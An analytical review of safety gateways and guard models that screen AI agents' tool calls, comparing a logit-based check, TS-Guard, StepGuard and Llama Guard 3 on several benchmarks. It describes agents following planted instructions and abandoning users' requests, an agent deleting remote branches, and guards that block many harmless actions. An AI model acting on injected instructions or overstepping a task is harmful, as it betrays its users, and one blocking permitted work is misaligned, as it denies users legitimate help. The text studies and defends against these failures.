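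Those intervals account only for sampling error, and they are valid only if the 101 calls resemble what agents really do. Son designed the gateway, wrote the calls and decided which were dangerous, and acknowledges that labels from other people would make the test stronger. The harmless calls may also be too easy. Only two of the 64 are in the "subtle" category and two in the "injection" category, where one would expect harmless calls that look like attacks. Even so, the gateway blocked one harmless call in seven. At these rates, if one call in a thousand were dangerous, more than 99% of the gateway's blocks would be false alarms.

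Son also ran the test at five values of α. F1 was 0.414 at 0.30, 0.667 at 0.50, and 0.789 at 0.70, 0.80 and 1.00. If the number of false alarms stayed at nine, the gateway caught 12 dangerous calls at 0.30, 23 at 0.50 and 30 at the three higher values. The rules alone catch ten, so the logit check would have added only two at 0.30. The counts did not change between 0.70 and 1.00, so the strictest setting did no worse on these calls.

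The earlier version of the paper gave different advice on setting α. It reported the best F1, 0.821, for values up to 0.75 and estimated that the default of 0.9 lowered F1 by about five points. Son has withdrawn those figures because no record of the runs survives. The abstract of that version also reported an F1 of 0.773 for the full gateway and 0.327 for what Son described as the gateway without the logit check. In the new results, F1 is 0.327 only when the attack-pattern filter is off as well, so the earlier test may have removed both.

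### The test on 260 operating-system actions

A larger set, also by Son, contains 260 actions, 50 of them written as attacks. The results imply that 176 are dangerous and 84 are safe. The full gateway caught 169 of the dangerous actions and blocked none of the safe ones, for an F1 of 0.980. Blocking every action would have given an F1 of 0.807, because two-thirds of the actions are dangerous.

The gateway reached this result in stages.

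| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logit check without bias correction | 64.8% |
| Bias correction added | 87.1% |
| Safety prompt added | 92.3% |
| Extra rule for privacy added | about 95% |
| Attack-pattern filter added | 97.3% |
| Every action blocked | 67.7% |

The bias correction brought the largest gain, 22 points. Without it, the logit check was slightly less accurate than blocking every action. One reason may be that Qwen2.5 7B was not trained as a guard and so starts with a strong preference for one label. If that label is "Safe", the high share of dangerous actions also makes the correction look better, as on the all-harmful sets that Liu and colleagues used.

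The stages may not all use the same actions. No whole number of correct answers out of 260 rounds to 64.8% or 87.1%. Those percentages do match 136 and 183 correct answers out of 210, which is the number of actions left after removing the 50 attacks. If the first two stages used only those 210 actions, the later gains are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The last two stages are hand-written rules, so the F1 of 0.980 measures the whole gateway, not the logit check alone. Son reports no held-out set of actions for a final test, and rules added while looking at a test set tend to work better on that set than on new cases.

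Son found no false alarms among 84 safe actions and concludes that the system can block actions without human review. But the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. On the 101 tool calls, the same gateway with the same model wrongly blocked 14%. The second result should carry more weight for anyone planning to deploy such a gate, because its harmless items have the form of real tool-call requests and include the file reads where the gateway made most of its mistakes.

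### Results on public test sets

Son also tested the logit check alone on the chatbot requests in HarmBench and XSTest, which other people wrote and labelled. All three models used the labels "Yes" and "No". The table's results for HarmBench's 100 copyright requests are calculated from the rates for the whole set and for the other 300 requests.

| Model | HarmBench, without copyright (300) | HarmBench, copyright only (100) | XSTest, unsafe prompts flagged | XSTest, safe prompts flagged | XSTest F1 |
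|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% | 50% | 100% | 86.4% | 0.649 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 6% | 98.5% | 51.6% | 0.749 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 22% | 99.5% | 55.6% | 0.740 |
| Every prompt flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.615 |

Every request in HarmBench is harmful, so the block rates of 98% to 99% don't show whether the models can tell harmful requests from safe ones. XSTest includes both kinds, and Qwen2.5 7B barely distinguished between them. It flagged all 200 unsafe prompts and 216 of the 250 safe ones, which gives an F1 only 0.034 above that of flagging everything. A model that flags this many safe prompts would be expected to block nearly all of HarmBench whether or not it could identify harmful requests.

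The similar block rates don't support Son's conclusion that the method catches unsafe content equally well with any of the three models, because the models reached high recall at very different false-positive rates, from 52% to 86%. On XSTest, recall minus the false-positive rate is 0.47 for Llama, 0.44 for Mistral and 0.14 for Qwen. This gap suggests that the base model matters, though a fair test would compare recall at the same false-positive rate.

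The copyright requests also suggest that the verdict depends heavily on the model when the question leaves room for interpretation. The template covers danger, harm and privacy but not copyright, so a model could reasonably answer "No". But Qwen blocked half of these requests, and Llama blocked 6%.

Smaller models do even worse. SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, blocked only about 13% of HarmBench, and a model with half a billion parameters flagged about 70% of safe prompts. Son concludes that small models cannot serve as a first filter unless developers train them to imitate a larger one. By the same standard, Qwen2.5 7B, the gateway's default model, also fails on XSTest.

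Qwen flagged 216 of 250 safe prompts on XSTest, but the gateway that uses it blocked none of the 84 safe actions. This difference is harder to explain. XSTest's safe prompts are written to sound dangerous, which may not be true of most of the actions. The gateway's blocking threshold of 0.90 may also have prevented false alarms that a threshold of 0.5 would have produced. Testing the gateway on harmless commands that look alarming, such as force-quitting a frozen program or deleting a folder of temporary files, would help separate these explanations.

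Son considers the choice of label words more important than the choice of model. The paper reports results with "Yes" and "No" on HarmBench and XSTest but with "Safe" and "Dangerous" on ToxicChat, so it does not isolate the effect of the words. Testing both pairs on the same prompts with the same model would show how much the words matter.

### Figures that changed between versions

On 1,000 ToxicChat conversations, the logit check with Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 0.679, compared with 0.675 for a 4-bit version of Llama Guard 3 and 0.662 for an 8-bit version. The difference between the two Llama Guard versions is about three times the logit check's lead over the 4-bit version, so the two methods are effectively tied. The logit check's recall was 10.5 points higher, so its precision must have been lower.

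*Governed MCP* doesn't state how many of the 1,000 conversations are toxic. If the share matches the full dataset, flagging every conversation would score about 0.13, and both methods do far better. If Son balanced the sample so that half are toxic, flagging every conversation would score 0.667, and neither method would be of much use at this setting.

These results differ widely from earlier ones. The earlier figures also differ between an early abstract of the companion paper on ProbeLogits and Astrobobo Content Engine's *Kernel-Level LLM Safety via Logit Inspection* (2026), a rewritten summary of the paper from April.

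| Version | Logit check, F1 on ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3, F1 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early abstract | 0.790 at α = 1, 0.837 at α = 0.5 | about 0.939 | 65 ms |
| April 2026 summary | 0.812 | matched or beaten by the logit check | 65 ms |
| July 2026 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 332 to 556 ms |

Llama Guard's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.68, an even larger drop than the logit check's. A fixed model should not score so differently on the same conversations, so the early figure probably came from other data or another way of scoring. The conclusion also changed, because the logit check had been clearly worse than Llama Guard and is now level with it. The July results are the ones to use because Son has archived the runs behind them, but nobody else has reproduced them.

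The early ToxicChat result gives a clue about what α multiplies. If the test used a threshold of 0.5, multiplying the whole corrected difference by α could not change any verdict, just as temperature scaling cannot. In that case, the F1 could change with α only if α multiplied the bias alone.

The original time of 65 milliseconds was also wrong because it was the time the model takes to process one token, whereas a check has to process the whole template and the proposed call. Son timed the full check again on a desktop computer without a graphics card, using 150 checks for each system.

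| System | Time per check |
|---|---|
| Logit check, Llama 3 8B, 4-bit | 332 ms |
| Logit check, Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 358 ms |
| Logit check, Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 556 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 4-bit | 851 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8-bit | 1,142 ms |

Llama 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 are about the same size, so the difference between 332 and 851 milliseconds probably comes from how they were run. Llama Guard wrote out its answer, and its template is likely longer because it lists the forbidden categories. Reading only the logits of Llama Guard's first token would save part of that time.

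The check is much slower in Anima OS itself, averaging 2.6 seconds on the 260 actions, because the system processes the prompt one token at a time, at 79 milliseconds per token. Even at 358 milliseconds per check, a single model can check only 2.8 calls per second. That is enough for one agent, which usually takes seconds to decide on its next step, but several agents sharing the model would have to queue.

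### What a single call leaves out

The logit check in *Governed MCP* receives a tool's name and arguments, but not the user's request or the agent's earlier steps. This is enough to judge some calls, such as one that overwrites the boot disk, which users rarely want. But other calls can't be judged without the missing context. For example, the check would receive the same input for the branch-deletion command in Anthropic's incident whether or not the user wanted the remote branches deleted.

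Harm can also come from a sequence of calls. An agent's job may include reading a customer list and posting files to websites, but posting the customer list to an unknown website is a leak. Son lists such sequences as a threat the gateway should handle, although the logit check judges each call separately.

TS-Guard, the guard model by Mou and colleagues, receives the user's request, every earlier action and its result, the proposed action and, where available, the tool descriptions. The proposed action includes the agent's intermediate reasoning, which the checker in Anthropic's auto mode does not receive. TS-Guard outputs a short analysis, followed by labels for whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is connected to a third-party attack, and whether the action is safe, controversial or unsafe.

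Mou and colleagues tested it on TS-Bench, their own collection of agent steps. The test set has 7,188 steps from three existing benchmarks. AgentHarm consists largely of harmful user requests, while AgentDojo and ASB include instructions that an attacker has planted in the material the agent works with. The table gives each check's F1 and the share of safe steps it flagged, counting controversial steps as unsafe. Those shares, and the row for flagging everything, follow from the published accuracy, recall and label counts.

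| Check | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 90.2% / 46% | 94.8% / 4% | 86.2% / 7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% / 78% | 63.0% / 29% | 56.6% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.2% / 88% | 63.0% / 78% | 50.5% / 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% / 18% | 24.8% / 8% | 33.3% / 4% |
| Every step flagged | 83.6% / 100% | 65.3% / 100% | 44.8% / 100% |

Giving a model the context is not enough to make it a good judge of an agent's actions. Qwen2.5 7B received the history and still flagged about four in five safe steps, much as it did on XSTest. On AgentHarm and ASB, its F1 is lower than it would be if it flagged every step. TS-Guard is the same model with further training. On AgentDojo, that training cut the share of safe steps it flagged from 78% to 7%, while recall fell only from 99% to 89%.

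TS-Guard is weakest on AgentHarm, where it flagged 46% of the safe steps. This is hard to see from its F1 of 90.2%, because 72% of the steps there count as unsafe. Of the three results, the one on ASB probably overstates TS-Guard's performance the most, since some of the training data came from other subject areas of the same benchmark.

Llama Guard 3, which was built to judge conversations, detects some kinds of threat much better than others. On AgentHarm, where the user's own words usually reveal the harm, it caught 81% of the unsafe steps, with fewer false alarms than TS-Guard. It caught only 22% on AgentDojo, where a planted instruction can lead an agent to send an ordinary-looking email to the wrong person. Such an email may contain nothing that fits a category of harmful content.

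### Training a guard not to block too much

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses guards' tendency to flag too much or too little. Its guard model has 4 billion parameters and sees the same kind of context as TS-Guard. The model can judge a proposed action before it runs or review a finished task.

The guard's training examples come in groups. A language model first generates a task in which the agent takes an unsafe action at a known step. The software keeps everything before that step and generates two other endings, one in which the agent declines the risky action and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. Because all three versions share the same history, the guard has to learn from the action itself. Each group also contains a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools, so the guard cannot learn to treat certain tools as always unsafe.

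After learning from 3,000 of these examples, the guard still flagged too many safe actions, so Zheng and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever class it judges less accurately. Suppose the guard is right on 75% of safe actions and 90% of unsafe ones, a gap of 0.15. With a target gap of zero and a strength setting of 1, each safe example gets a weight of 1.15, while each unsafe example keeps a weight of 1. The accuracy gap between the classes was 8 points with this method, compared with 13 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

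The next table shows Zheng and colleagues' results on the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench, with accuracy followed by F1. The AgentHarm results are not comparable with those in the previous table, because this test appears to leave out the controversial steps.

| Check | AgentDojo | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard, 4B | 95.7% / 93.0% | 73.8% / 75.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, before the training | 86.6% / 72.6% | 72.1% / 65.9% |
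| TS-Guard, 7B | 91.7% / 83.5% | 76.2% / 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% / 90.3% | 68.8% / 76.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.0% / 26.1% | 82.2% / 82.3% |

StepGuard does best on AgentDojo, where it beats the much larger GPT-5.4. On AgentHarm, training raised its accuracy by less than two points, and Llama Guard 3 clearly beats it. An operator who expects both harmful users and planted instructions might therefore do better with two different checks than with the single guard that has the best average.

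In the retest, TS-Guard had the same accuracy on AgentDojo as in the original test, but its F1 fell from 86.2% to 83.5%. If both tests used the same 1,220 steps, TS-Guard caught about 73% of the unsafe ones in the retest, down from 89%, but raised far fewer false alarms. A small change in the prompt or settings can apparently shift the balance between missed unsafe steps and false alarms.

Both teams also let their guards intervene while an agent was working. Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, where it reduced the success rate of attacks by 77.3% and the share of ordinary tasks completed by 2.8 points. Mou and colleagues returned TS-Guard's analysis to the agent so that it could choose another action instead of stopping. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and the agents completed about 10% more of their ordinary tasks under attack. The increase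 in completed tasks is plausible because an agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's request, and a warning can bring it back to the task. The two teams used different agents and measures, so their results do not show which guard protects better.

### Context, training and the form of the answer

Nobody has directly compared the accuracy of written judgments and token probabilities, so these results don't show that written judgments are more accurate. TS-Guard and StepGuard differ from ProbeLogits in three ways: they see the history, are trained on agent steps, and write out an answer. Son reports no results on TS-Bench, and an F1 of 0.789 on 101 calls that the gateway's author wrote is not comparable to an F1 of 0.930 on AgentDojo.

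A label-token score can reflect more than a single call, because the template can include the user's request and the earlier tool calls, as in Anthropic's fast pass. Developers could also train a guard on StepGuard's examples to answer with one word, then read the logits of that word. Comparing this guard on TS-Bench with one that writes its analysis first would show what the analysis adds.

The analysis also takes time to write. In Anima OS, a 7-billion-parameter model writes about 12.7 tokens per second, so a 100-token analysis would add about eight seconds to every tool call. Faster hardware shortens this delay, but a written analysis still takes longer than a label-token check. A longer history slows the label-token check too, although the software can store the model's work on earlier steps and process only the new ones.
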